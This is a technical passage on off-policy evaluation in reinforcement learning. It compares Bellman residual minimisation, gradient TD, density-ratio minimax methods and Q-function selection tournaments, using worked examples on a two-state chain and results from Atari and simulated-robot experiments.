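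| Steps before bootstrapping | FQE multiplier | Estimate for state 1 (best fit 1.01) | Usable starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 9.25 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 2% |

The second step removes nearly all the error but reduces the usable data by a third. Later steps bring little improvement, so a moderate $n$ is best here, though in practice the true values are unknown and can't guide the choice.

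TD($\lambda$) averages targets of all lengths instead of using a single $n$, with weights that fall by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step. Yu's analysis of emphatic TD also included the first proof that ordinary TD($\lambda$) converges off-policy when $\lambda$ is large enough. A large $\lambda$ has the same drawback, since it puts more weight on long products of probability ratios.

The required $n$ grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, so usable data can become scarce very quickly. With equal shares and $\gamma = 0.99$, FQE on the chain converges only once $n$ reaches 19. The behaviour policy makes 19 consecutive moves to the right from only one starting point in 524,288.

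## Replacing the iteration with a loss or a comparison of candidates

TD and FQE can diverge because their targets change with the estimate. Ordinary regression avoids this by minimising one fixed loss. $Q^\pi$ is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation $f = Tf$, so the obvious loss for a value function is its violation of that equation. Bellman residual minimisation minimises $\|Tf - f\|_\mu^2$ over the function class.

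On the two-state chain with zero rewards, $Tf - f$ is $0.8\theta$ in state 1 and $-0.2\theta$ in state 2, so the loss is $(0.04 + 0.6p)\,\theta^2$. The minimum is at the correct answer, $\theta = 0$, for every $p$, including $p = 1/3$, where TD, FQE and LSTD all fail. Gradient descent with small steps converges to this minimum because it differentiates the target as well as the estimate.

The method also does well when the class does not contain the true values. With rewards of −0.7 and 0.2 and 33% of the data at state 1, it gives $\theta = 0.89$, so the estimates are 0.89 and 1.78. The true values are 1.1 and 2, and the TD fixed point was 9.25 and 18.5. The largest remaining error, 0.22, is ten times the largest Bellman error, 0.022, which is the most the bound $\|f - Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \|Tf - f\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ allows.

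### The double-sampling problem

This worked because the chain's transitions are deterministic. In general, $Tf$ is an average over next states, and the data usually contain only one next state for each state-action pair. Write

$$\delta_f = r + \gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a)$$

for the gap between a single target and the estimate. Its mean at a given pair is $Tf - f$, but the mean of its square is larger:

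$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta_f^2] = \|Tf - f\|_\mu^2 + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma f(s',a') \mid s,a\big)\big].$$

Ordinary regression has a variance term too, but its label noise is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one has the lowest average loss. Here the variance depends on $f$, so minimising the average of $\delta_f^2$ favours functions that vary little between possible next states.

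For example, suppose state A pays nothing and leads to B or C with equal probability. B pays 1, C pays −1, and the process then ends. The true values are 0, 1 and −1. Half the data come from A and a quarter from each of the others. With $\gamma = 0.9$, estimates of 0, $c$ and $-c$ have the loss

$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.81\,c^2.$$

The first term is the squared Bellman error and the second is the variance at A. The correct value, $c = 1$, has a loss of 0.405, which is higher than the loss of 0.22 at $c = 0.55$. Minimizing this loss therefore gives values about half the right size, even with a table and unlimited data, while FQE with the same table reaches the correct values in two rounds.

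In 1995, Baird proposed a solution for problems with a simulator, which is to draw two independent next states from the same state-action pair and multiply the two temporal-difference errors. The expected value of the product is the squared Bellman error at that pair.

### Completeness returns as a demand on a second class

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed in 2008 to estimate the variance and subtract it. The variance is the error that remains when the best possible predictor fits the targets $r + \gamma f(s',a')$. A second function class $\mathcal{G}$ can supply that predictor, which gives the corrected loss

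$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta_f^2] - \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(r + \gamma f(s',a') - g(s,a)\big)^2\Big] = \|Tf - f\|_\mu^2 - \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\|Tf - g\|_\mu^2.$$

If $\mathcal{G}$ contains $Tf$, the last term is zero and the correction is exact. In the three-state example, the correction leaves $\tfrac12(1-c)^2$, which is smallest at the true value, $c=1$. If $\mathcal{G}$ does not contain $Tf$, the correction also subtracts part of the Bellman error. The method therefore needs $\mathcal{G}$ to contain the Bellman image of every function in $\mathcal{F}$. Jiang and Xie point out that using $\mathcal{F}$ as $\mathcal{G}$ turns this requirement into Bellman completeness.

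When the same linear class is used in both roles, the corrected loss reduces to $\|f - \Pi Tf\|_\mu^2$ by Pythagoras's theorem. The TD fixed point makes this zero, so the method becomes LSTD. On the chain with 33% of the data at state 1, the correction moves the answer from 0.89 to 9.25. There was no variance to remove, so the correction subtracted only the part of the Bellman error that the class could not represent. With a table as $\mathcal{G}$, the answer would have stayed at 0.89.

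When $\mathcal{F}$ contains $Q^\pi$ and $\mathcal{G}$ contains all the images, the error in the policy's value is at most of the order

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a $\mathcal{G}$ no larger than $\mathcal{F}$. This is similar to the guarantee for FQE, but $C$ only has to compare the data with the target policy's occupancy as a whole, not with each step separately. On the other hand, every evaluation of the corrected loss contains a regression over $\mathcal{G}$, which makes the training of neural networks a minimax problem. Jiang and Xie note that such problems can be difficult to tune.

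### Gradient TD

Gradient TD methods minimise the projected Bellman error by small steps, without storing or inverting a matrix. In the notation of the linear methods,

$$\|f - \Pi Tf\|_\mu^2 = (b - A\theta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b - A\theta),$$

and the downhill direction is $A^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b - A\theta)$. This is a product of several averages, so multiplying their values from one transition gives a biased estimate. Sutton and co-authors dealt with this in 2008 and 2009 by learning part of the product separately. In the version called GTD2, a second vector $y$ estimates $\Sigma^{-1}(b - A\theta)$:

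$$y \leftarrow y + \beta\,(\delta_f - \phi^\top y)\,\phi, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')\,(\phi^\top y).$$

The first update regresses the gap $\delta_f$ on the features. If $\beta$ is much larger than $\alpha$, $y$ adjusts quickly while $\theta$ barely moves, so $\theta$ approximately follows the gradient. The computation per transition grows linearly with the number of features, compared with quadratically for LSTD.

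Off-policy data cannot make the averaged updates diverge if the steps are small enough. To see this, suppose the class contains the true value function, write $e$ for the error in $\theta$, and let both step sizes be equal and very small. The updates then behave like the equations $\dot y = -Ae - \Sigma y$ and $\dot e = A^\top y$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12\big(\|y\|^2 + \|e\|^2\big) = -y^\top A e - y^\top\Sigma y + e^\top A^\top y = -\,y^\top\Sigma y \le 0.$$

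The terms with $A$ cancel, whatever the signs of its eigenvalues. The total can stop shrinking only when $y$ stays at zero, which requires $Ae = 0$. If $A$ is invertible, that means $e = 0$.

Despite their name, these methods do not follow the exact gradient of the projected Bellman error, because $y$ is only an estimate. In their paper on proximal gradient TD, Liu and colleagues showed that GTD2 does follow the exact gradients of a different problem,

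$$\min_\theta\max_y\;\; y^\top(b - A\theta) - \tfrac12\,y^\top\Sigma y.$$

The inner maximum is half the squared projected Bellman error, so minimizing it gives the same solution. This form made it possible to use the standard theory of stochastic gradients to prove the first finite-sample bounds for the family.

Minimizing the loss is stable but slow, because the loss squares the matrix $A$. On the chain with equal shares of the data and zero rewards, TD with a step size of 0.1 increases the error by 2% a step. GTD2 with both step sizes at 0.1 reduces the error, but takes about 430 averaged steps to halve it. With 33% of the data at state 1, GTD2 takes about 1.3 million steps.

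Gradient TD removes the divergence, but it has the same fixed point as TD, FQE and LSTD, so it can still settle on inaccurate values. On the chain with rewards −0.7 and 0.2, those 1.3 million steps take gradient TD halfway to 9.25.

### Checking the Bellman equation with density ratios

To estimate one number for the whole policy, we don't need the Bellman error to be zero everywhere. Let $J$ be the policy's true value and $J_f$ the value that an estimate $f$ implies, which is the average of $f$ over the starting pairs. Since the occupancy $d^\pi$ mixes starting pairs and successors in proportions $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$,

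$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f] = (1-\gamma)J_f + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s',a')].$$

The average reward under $d^\pi$ is $(1-\gamma)J$. Combining the two gives

$$J - J_f = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[Tf - f] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^\pi\,\delta_f], \qquad w^\pi = \frac{d^\pi}{\mu}.$$

The Bellman error appears here without a square, so one next state per pair is enough and double sampling is no longer a problem. The difficulty is that $w^\pi$ is unknown. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore use a class $\mathcal{W}$ of possible ratios and choose the $f$ that does best against the worst of them:

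$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,\delta_f]\big|.$$

If $\mathcal{W}$ contains $w^\pi$, the error in the policy's value is at most this maximum divided by $1-\gamma$. If $\mathcal{F}$ also contains $Q^\pi$, the smallest maximum is zero, and with unlimited data the estimated value is exactly right. Neither class has to be closed under the Bellman operator. (A mixture of members of $\mathcal{W}$ that equals $w^\pi$ is also sufficient.)

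The guarantee covers the policy's value, but the function itself can be wrong. Take the chain with rewards −0.7 and 0.2 again, with the target policy starting in state 1, and suppose $\mathcal{W}$ contains only the true ratio. The occupancies are 0.1 and 0.9, so the average Bellman error is

$$0.1\,(0.8\theta - 0.7) + 0.9\,(0.2 - 0.2\theta) = 0.11 - 0.1\theta.$$

This is zero at $\theta = 1.1$. The estimates are 1.1 and 2.2, so the policy's value is exact and the estimate for state 2 is off by 0.2. The answer doesn't depend on how much of the data comes from each state, as long as both appear.

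Uehara and colleagues also swap the two roles. Their other method learns the ratio, uses value functions to test it, and estimates the policy's value from the weighted rewards. The loss is

$$\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big|(1-\gamma)J_f + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,\big(\gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a)\big)\big]\Big|,$$

which is zero for the true ratio whatever $f$ is. This time $\mathcal{F}$ must contain $Q^\pi$, or a mixture that equals it, for the error bound to hold. Having $w^\pi$ in $\mathcal{W}$ is sufficient but not always necessary. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains nothing but $Q^\pi$, a suitable constant weight gives the right value. Unlike the method in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, neither version needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

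When both classes are linear in the same features, the solution is again LSTD. So LSTD gives the right policy value whenever the density ratio is linear in the features, even if $Q^\pi$ is not. On the chain, the ratio is linear in the features when state 1 has 2/11 of the data, because the ratios are then 0.55 and 1.1, proportional to the features 1 and 2. LSTD then gives $\theta = 1.1$.

A larger $\mathcal{W}$ is more likely to contain the right ratio, but each extra function adds a condition that $f$ must meet, and with limited data some will fail by chance. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses these conditions to build confidence intervals. The method keeps every $f$ in the class whose weighted gaps are within sampling error of zero for all the test functions, and the smallest and largest values of $J_f$ among them form the interval. If some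 $f$ in the class has the right $J_f$ and meets every condition exactly, the interval contains the policy's value with high probability. The interval is wide when the test functions carry little information about the target policy. One can also combine ratios with functions that represent possible Bellman errors, and the guarantee then holds if either set is adequate.

As with FORE, a class that contains the right ratio may have to be very large, so Foster and colleagues' hardness result still applies to these methods.

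### Choosing between finished estimates

Someone who runs FQE with several networks and learning rates gets several Q-functions and has to choose one. In supervised learning, they could compare the candidates' errors on held-out data. Here the held-out average of $\delta_f^2$ has the double-sampling bias, and correcting it requires a second function class with its own settings. Jiang and Xie note that the problem remains even with only two candidates, one of which is exactly $Q^\pi$.

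Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found a way to build the missing class from the candidates themselves. Their method, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), relies on the fact that realizability is enough for state aggregation. It compares candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ as follows:

1. Round both functions' values to a grid.
2. Put state-action pairs in the same group if they agree on both rounded values.
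3. Average the targets $r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$ within each group, and measure how far $Q_i$ is from these averages in the $\mu$-norm.

The score of $Q_i$ is its largest distance over all opponents $Q_j$, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. A grid spacing of $\epsilon$ gives at most about $(V_{\max}/\epsilon)^2$ groups, however many states there are. Apart from rounding, a partition built from $Q^\pi$ and any opponent can represent $Q^\pi$, so $Q^\pi$ scores zero. When a wrong candidate is compared with $Q^\pi$, the only fixed point on their partition is $Q^\pi$, so the wrong candidate gets a positive score. Comparisons between two wrong candidates can give misleading results, but they cannot lower either one's largest distance.

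Xie and Jiang stated the method for finding the best policy, where it needs on the order of

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

transitions for a loss of $\epsilon V_{\max}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the denominator alone contributes a factor of $10^{12}$. Half of the fourth power comes from the number of groups, which grows as the grid gets finer.

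This did not refute Chen and Jiang's conjecture, because it relies on a stronger coverage assumption. The behaviour policy must take every action with at least a minimum probability in every state, and the probability of any transition must be at most a constant times the next state's share of the data. Foster and colleagues' first construction violates the second condition, since unplanted states lead to Z, where no data start. Almost any large problem with deterministic transitions also violates it, because each transition that occurs has probability one, so the constant would have to be at least one divided by the next state's share.

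Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made BVFT practical and adapted it to policy evaluation. They noticed that on a very fine grid every group contains a single transition, so the score becomes the average of $\delta_f^2$, which is biased upward. A coarser grid reduces this bias but increases the rounding error, which eventually becomes the larger problem. They therefore try several grids and use the one with the lowest loss. On five Atari games and four simple control problems, BVFT nearly always chose better policies than the squared gap did, and sometimes needed only a twentieth of the data that FQE selection needed.

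### A tournament based on LSTD

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, applied the same idea to LSTD, which also needs only realizability. They use the two candidates as two features. If one of the candidates is $Q^\pi$, the right weights are $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and it only remains to check which pair satisfies the LSTD equation. Extended to $m$ candidates, the score is

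$$\max_{k}\,\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[Q_k\,\delta_{Q_i}]\big|,$$

and the lowest score again wins. The method, LSTD-Tournament, needs no grid and no regression, only $m^2$ averages. Halving the permitted error takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times for BVFT. The error bound is proportional to $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the LSTD matrix for the pairs that include $Q^\pi$. Two nearly proportional candidates make this value tiny, which is common when they come from similar settings of one algorithm.

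Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, replace the test function $Q_k$ with the difference $h = Q_i - Q_j$. If $Q_j$ is the truth, $h$ is the error of $Q_i$, and

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[h\,\delta_{Q_i}]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h\,(h - \gamma h')\big]\big|,$$

where $h'$ is the value of $h$ at the next pair. They subtract a quarter of the right-hand side from each comparison, which stops a very poor opponent from ruining a good candidate's score. Their guarantee requires the right-hand side to be at least $\kappa\|h\|_\mu^2$ for differences from the best candidate. This can hold even when candidates are nearly identical. Off-policy it can also fail, and a second version therefore weights the data by an estimated occupancy ratio, which ensures $\kappa \ge 1-\sqrt\gamma$ if the ratio is exact.

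The chain shows why the weighting can matter. Suppose there are two candidates, a good estimate with values 1 and 2 for the two states, and the TD fixed point, with values 9.25 and 18.5. The true values are 1.1 and 2, and 33% of the data come from state 1. Lower scores are better.

| Criterion | Score of (1, 2) | Score of (9.25, 18.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared gap | 0.003 | 16.6 |
| BVFT, with a grid that separates the states | 0.06 | 4.1 |
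| LSTD-Tournament | 0.31 | 0 |
| Pairwise differences | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pairwise differences with exact weights | 0 | 15.3 |

LSTD-Tournament and the unweighted differences choose the terrible estimate, which is the TD fixed point. Both candidates are multiples of the chain's feature, so every test function is too, and the TD fixed point passes all such tests by definition. Neither guarantee helps here, because the LSTD matrix is singular and $\kappa$ is only 0.0013. The squared gap chooses correctly because the transitions are deterministic.

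The table compares what the methods in this section need with what FQE needs.

| Method | Value class | Extra class | Coverage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | Bellman complete | None | Each step of the target policy | Repeated regressions |
| Corrected residual minimisation | Contains $Q^\pi$ | Contains all Bellman images | Occupancy | Minimax, or LSTD if linear |
| Gradient TD | Linear, contains $Q^\pi$ | None | $A$ invertible | Cheap steps, but often many |
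| Minimax with ratios | Contains $Q^\pi$ | Contains $w^\pi$ | Occupancy | Minimax, or LSTD if linear |
| BVFT | $Q^\pi$ is a candidate | None | Merged process for each pair | $m^2$ comparisons on several grids |
| LSTD-Tournament | $Q^\pi$ is a candidate | None | Pairwise LSTD matrices far from singular | $m^2$ averages |

### How the selectors perform

Liu and colleagues tested selection on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They made 15 versions of the simulator with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of noise. One version served as the real environment and supplied 3,200 transitions. For each set, the candidates were the target policy's Q-functions in the 15 versions, computed by averaging 128 simulated runs from each required state and action. This ensures that the true Q-function is among the candidates and that the candidates don't depend on FQE's training.

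LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method; others sometimes beat it but failed badly when the real environment changed. BVFT mostly made the same choices as the squared gap, probably because 3,200 transitions were too few to fill its groups. Selection was hardest when the candidates differed by a moderate amount, because very similar candidates all give nearly the right value and very different ones are easy to tell apart.

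Van der Laan and colleagues repeated the Hopper comparison and added 220 problems from DeepOPE, a benchmark of simulated robots. For each of these problems, the candidates were 60 neural networks trained by FQE. The table gives the mean absolute error in the policy's value when 3,200 transitions were used to select a candidate. The weighted version tempered its weights by taking the fifth root of the estimated ratios, which limits their variance.

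| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE, as a share of the range of policy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise differences, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Average squared gap | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On Hopper, the selectors differed widely, and the squared gap was by far the worst. Weighting did not help there, but it gave the lowest overall errors in separate tests where about a tenth of the recorded trajectories followed the target policy. On DeepOPE, the four tournament methods were almost equal, and all had errors of about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies, which makes it hard to tell good policies from bad ones. No selector can be more accurate than its best candidate, and on DeepOPE every candidate came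 from FQE.

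## What happens with neural networks

Most current applications represent the Q-function with a neural network, a case the exact theory hardly covers. Unlike a linear class, whose features are fixed, a network changes its features as it trains. Gradient descent may also stop short of the network's best fit, so each round of FQE solves its regression only approximately. Researchers can measure whether a network's estimates diverge and, in a simulator, how far they are from the true values. They rarely measure the inherent Bellman error, which depends on every function the network can represent. People who blame a failure on missing completeness usually infer this from other measurements.

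### How often deep Q-learning diverges

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games, combines all three elements of the deadly triad. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured how often this kind of training goes wrong. They ran 336 variants of DQN three times on each of 57 Atari games. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They defined soft divergence as a run's estimates exceeding this limit.

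No run diverged without bound, but 61% of the plain Q-learning runs showed soft divergence. Estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100.

| Method | Change | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | From 1 to 10 rewards before bootstrapping | 94% to 21% |
| Q-learning | From small to larger networks | 53% to 67% |
| Q-learning | From uniform sampling to strong prioritisation | 52% to 77% |
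| Double Q-learning | From uniform sampling to strong prioritisation | 2% to 23% |

Prioritisation replays transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from the on-policy distribution. The effects of prioritisation and longer targets agree with the linear theory. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the next action and a frozen copy to evaluate it. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates, and the frozen copy also serves as a target network. A variant that corrected the overestimation without bootstrapping from a frozen copy had a rate of 33%, compared with about 10% for double Q-learning, so both the correction and the frozen copy seem to help.

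Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like a table and so give more stable estimates, but their estimates were less stable than those of smaller networks. Enlarging a function class can break completeness, which would be consistent with this result, but they did not test that explanation. The larger networks still played better. All these rates were measured while learning a policy, when the target policy keeps changing, so we can't infer from them how often FQE diverges for a fixed policy.

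Van Hasselt and colleagues added a parameter to the two-state chain to show how estimates can recover. The estimates become $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, and TD learns both $w$ and $u$. With equal shares, $\gamma = 0.9$ and very small steps, $w$ grows while $u$ is below about 2.35 and shrinks once $u$ is above that. Meanwhile, $u$ rises towards 3, faster when $w$ is large. Starting from $w=1$ and $u=0$, the estimate for state 2 therefore climbs from 2 to about 11 and then falls to zero. The extra parameter lets the class match or closely approximate any pair of values, so the class is complete for practical purposes.

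### When more data makes FQE worse

Fixing the features makes it possible to study FQE separately from the training of the network. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues did this on six standard control tasks in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021). For each task, they trained a policy by direct interaction and used its final version as the target policy. They took the features for linear FQE and LSTD from the last hidden layer of that policy's value network. Every data set contained a million transitions from the target policy, plus transitions from random or weaker policies.

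Adding random data generally made FQE worse. With data from weaker policies, its error sometimes grew exponentially over the rounds. LSTD, which does not iterate, also became less accurate. True values averaged 321 on Hopper and 337 on Walker2d, and LSTD's typical errors were as follows:

| Random transitions added | Error on Hopper | Error on Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
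| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation, because the target policy supplied at least a third of every data set. No state-action pair was therefore more than three times as common under the target policy as in the data. With complete features and this much data, the error should in theory have grown only modestly. Its exponential growth suggests that the features were far from complete, although Wang and colleagues said that they could not verify whether such assumptions held.

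Wang and colleagues also asked whether FQE was accurate enough to tell the target policy from each of four weaker policies per task. Its error was smaller than the gap between the two policies' values in only 5 of 24 cases, four of them on the HalfCheetah task. In nine cases the error exceeded 1,000. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it compares errors at individual states with a gap between averages, and errors at individual states can cancel in an average. But FQE also had an advantage, since they used the true values to choose the best ridge penalty, which nobody could do in practice. They also noted that importance sampling would have worked well here, because so many trajectories came from the target policy.

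### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

With a neural network, it is tempting to give up on FQE and minimise the Bellman error directly. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found that this usually gives worse values. Write $\Delta = f - Q^\pi$ for the value error of an estimate. Subtracting the Bellman equation for $Q^\pi$ gives

$$(f - Tf)(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')].$$

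Value errors of the same sign and similar size at successive steps nearly cancel in the Bellman error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If the error instead alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ along a trajectory, the Bellman error has magnitude 1.99 at every step. An estimate that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of 1, which is smaller than that of the alternating estimate even though its values are a hundred times less accurate. When the average Bellman error under the target policy's occupancy is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

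Fujimoto and colleagues checked this on a single HalfCheetah trajectory of 1,000 steps from the target policy, so that no relevant transition was missing.

| Method | Mean Bellman error | Mean value error |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Regression on complete returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The order of the methods is exactly reversed between the two columns. When both estimates came from the same algorithm on on-policy data, their errors were strongly correlated, probably because one algorithm tends to produce similar biases each time.

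Missing transitions cause a separate problem. Suppose the data contain a transition from $x$ to $x'$ with zero reward, but none that starts at $x'$. An estimate with $f(x) = C$ and $f(x') = C/\gamma$ then has zero Bellman error on the data for any $C$. Residual minimisation can reduce its loss by changing $f(x')$, even though no data support the change. Such gaps are normal in tasks with continuous actions, because the exact action that the target policy would take next almost never appears in the data.

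FQE freezes the targets during each regression, so it can't do this and relies on the network to generalise to next state-action pairs that aren't in the data. Suppose a round fits its targets exactly. The largest error on the data then shrinks if $\gamma$ times the largest expected error at the next pairs is smaller than the current largest error on the data. FQE therefore needs good generalisation during training, when the network's features may still be poor.

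The main comparison used five simulated robot tasks. The dynamics and the target policy were deterministic, so the double-sampling problem did not arise. The behaviour policy was a noisy copy of the target policy. At noise level 0.1, it took a uniformly random action 10% of the time and otherwise added a little Gaussian noise. For this noise level, the table shows the mean squared Bellman error, and the value error as a share of the average true value.

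| Task | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| Hopper | 3.5 | 47% | 18 | 3% |
| Walker2d | 2.1 | 37% | 89 | 4% |
| Ant | 5.4 | 81% | 838 | 11% |
| Humanoid | 0.5 | 69% | 138 | 3% |

FQE was more accurate than residual minimisation on all 25 off-policy data sets. At the highest noise level, 0.5, its value errors were 10% to 30%, compared with 43% to 63% for residual minimisation. These networks could reach a very low Bellman error on the recorded pairs. But completeness also concerns the pairs outside the data, where the target policy's next actions lie, and the experiment did not test it there.

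### More parameters than data points

A model with more parameters than distinct state-action pairs in the data can usually match every regression target exactly. This removes the fitting error that causes trouble on the two-state chain, but TD can still diverge, as it does in Baird's example, which has eight weights for seven states. Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, prove that a linear model with surplus parameters converges if it is trained with a target network and meets a condition on how it extrapolates.

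Suppose the data contain $k$ distinct pairs. Let the rows of $M$ be their features, the rows of $N$ the average features of the pairs that follow them, and $R$ the vector of rewards. If the parameters start at zero, each full regression finds the smallest parameters that fit all the targets. If $q$ is the vector of current estimates on the data, the estimates at the next pairs are $NM^\dagger q$, where $M^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse. A round of FQE is therefore

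$$q \leftarrow R + \gamma\,NM^\dagger q.$$

The data distribution no longer appears, as under completeness. Each row of $NM^\dagger$ contains the weights used to extrapolate from the estimates on the data to the estimate at a next pair. If the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1, no estimate at a next pair can be larger in magnitude than the largest estimate on the data. Each round then multiplies the largest error on the data by at most $\gamma$. Che and colleagues also allow other matrix norms, as long as the norm of $NM^\dagger$ is at most 1.

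This condition can fail when the data are incomplete. In the two-state chain with data only at state 1, FQE diverges and $NM^\dagger = 2$. Adding a second feature that is zero at state 1 makes the model over-parameterised but leaves $NM^\dagger$ unchanged.

With a small enough step size $\alpha$ and the condition in the sup norm, the method converges if the target network stays frozen for at least

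$$1 + \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\gamma) - \log\big((1+\gamma)\sqrt{k}\big)}{\log(1-\alpha\lambda)} \right\rceil$$

steps, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $MM^\top D$ and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the data shares. For the seven-state version of Baird's example with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 161 steps.

The condition always holds when the data include every state-action pair and the updates use exact averages, since $NM^\dagger$ is then the true transition matrix. But then a model with linearly independent feature vectors and more parameters than pairs can represent every function, so it is Bellman complete, and the result for complete data is another case of FQE converging under completeness. Che and colleagues bound the model's error by $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the misspecification error, which is zero here.

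When the data consist of complete trajectories, every next pair except the last is also in the data, and the rows of $NM^\dagger$ contain observed transition frequencies, which add up to 1. However, the behaviour policy chose the recorded next actions, so each transition needs a weight equal to the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that action. These weights can make a row add up to more than 1. In a test on a small four-room gridworld, the method diverged with the plain ratios but converged after Che and colleagues divided each ratio by the sum of the ratios over all transitions from the same pair.

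This correction requires repeated visits to the same pair. If a pair appears only once, its weight divided by the sum of weights is 1, whatever the target policy. In a continuous task, nearly every pair appears only once, so the method would evaluate the behaviour policy.

The error bound has a similar limitation. It adds up three terms: sampling error, the part of the best parameters that the data features don't determine, and misspecification. A factor for extrapolating from the data to all other pairs multiplies each term. The sampling term is proportional to

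$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of times the rarest pair in the data appears. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n_{\min} = 1$, this term alone exceeds 100, although no value can be larger than 10.

The combination works well on Baird's example with $\gamma = 0.95$. At the long-run rates Che and colleagues report, TD's error grows by 12% a step, while the error with the target network halves about every 180 steps. Halving the error takes about 36,000 steps with residual minimisation and 150,000 with the gradient method GTD2.

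These results are for linear models, but a very wide network behaves almost like one if its features barely change during training. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) uses this approximation to derive a formula for how the value function evolves in the limit of infinite width, but notes that the usual assumptions conflict with common reinforcement learning practice. Surplus parameters and a target network may help explain why deep Q-learning often works, but the theorem does not show that it will work.

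### Optimisers, normalisation and loss functions

Researchers have more recently studied how a gradient step on one state-action pair changes the estimates at others. Let $K(x',x)$ be the inner product of the network's gradients at $x'$ and $x$. A small step that raises the estimate at $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x)$ also raises the estimate at the next pair $x'$ in proportion to $K(x',x)$. If $\gamma K(x',x)$ is larger than $K(x,x)$, the target rises more than the estimate does, and the gap between them grows. This happens when updating state 1 of the two-state chain, where $K(x,x) = 1$ and $\gamma K(x',x) = 1.8$.

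*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to a whole data set and to Adam, the optimiser that most deep reinforcement learning uses. It collects the inner products in the matrix $S = \gamma K(X',X) - K(X,X)$, where $K$ includes Adam's scaling of each parameter. If every eigenvalue of $S$ has a negative real part, training is stable for small enough learning rates. This condition is the nonlinear counterpart of the one on $A$ for linear TD.

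Qiao and colleagues illustrate the criterion on two offline tasks. The training loss converged on the task where the predicted dynamics were stable, and exploded on the one where they crossed the stability boundary. The analysis assumes that the gradients and the choice of next actions are fixed, so it describes behaviour late in training and cannot predict at the start whether a run will fail. They also modified Adam to keep the weight matrices closer to orthogonal, and report more stable training and better policies on a range of offline benchmarks.

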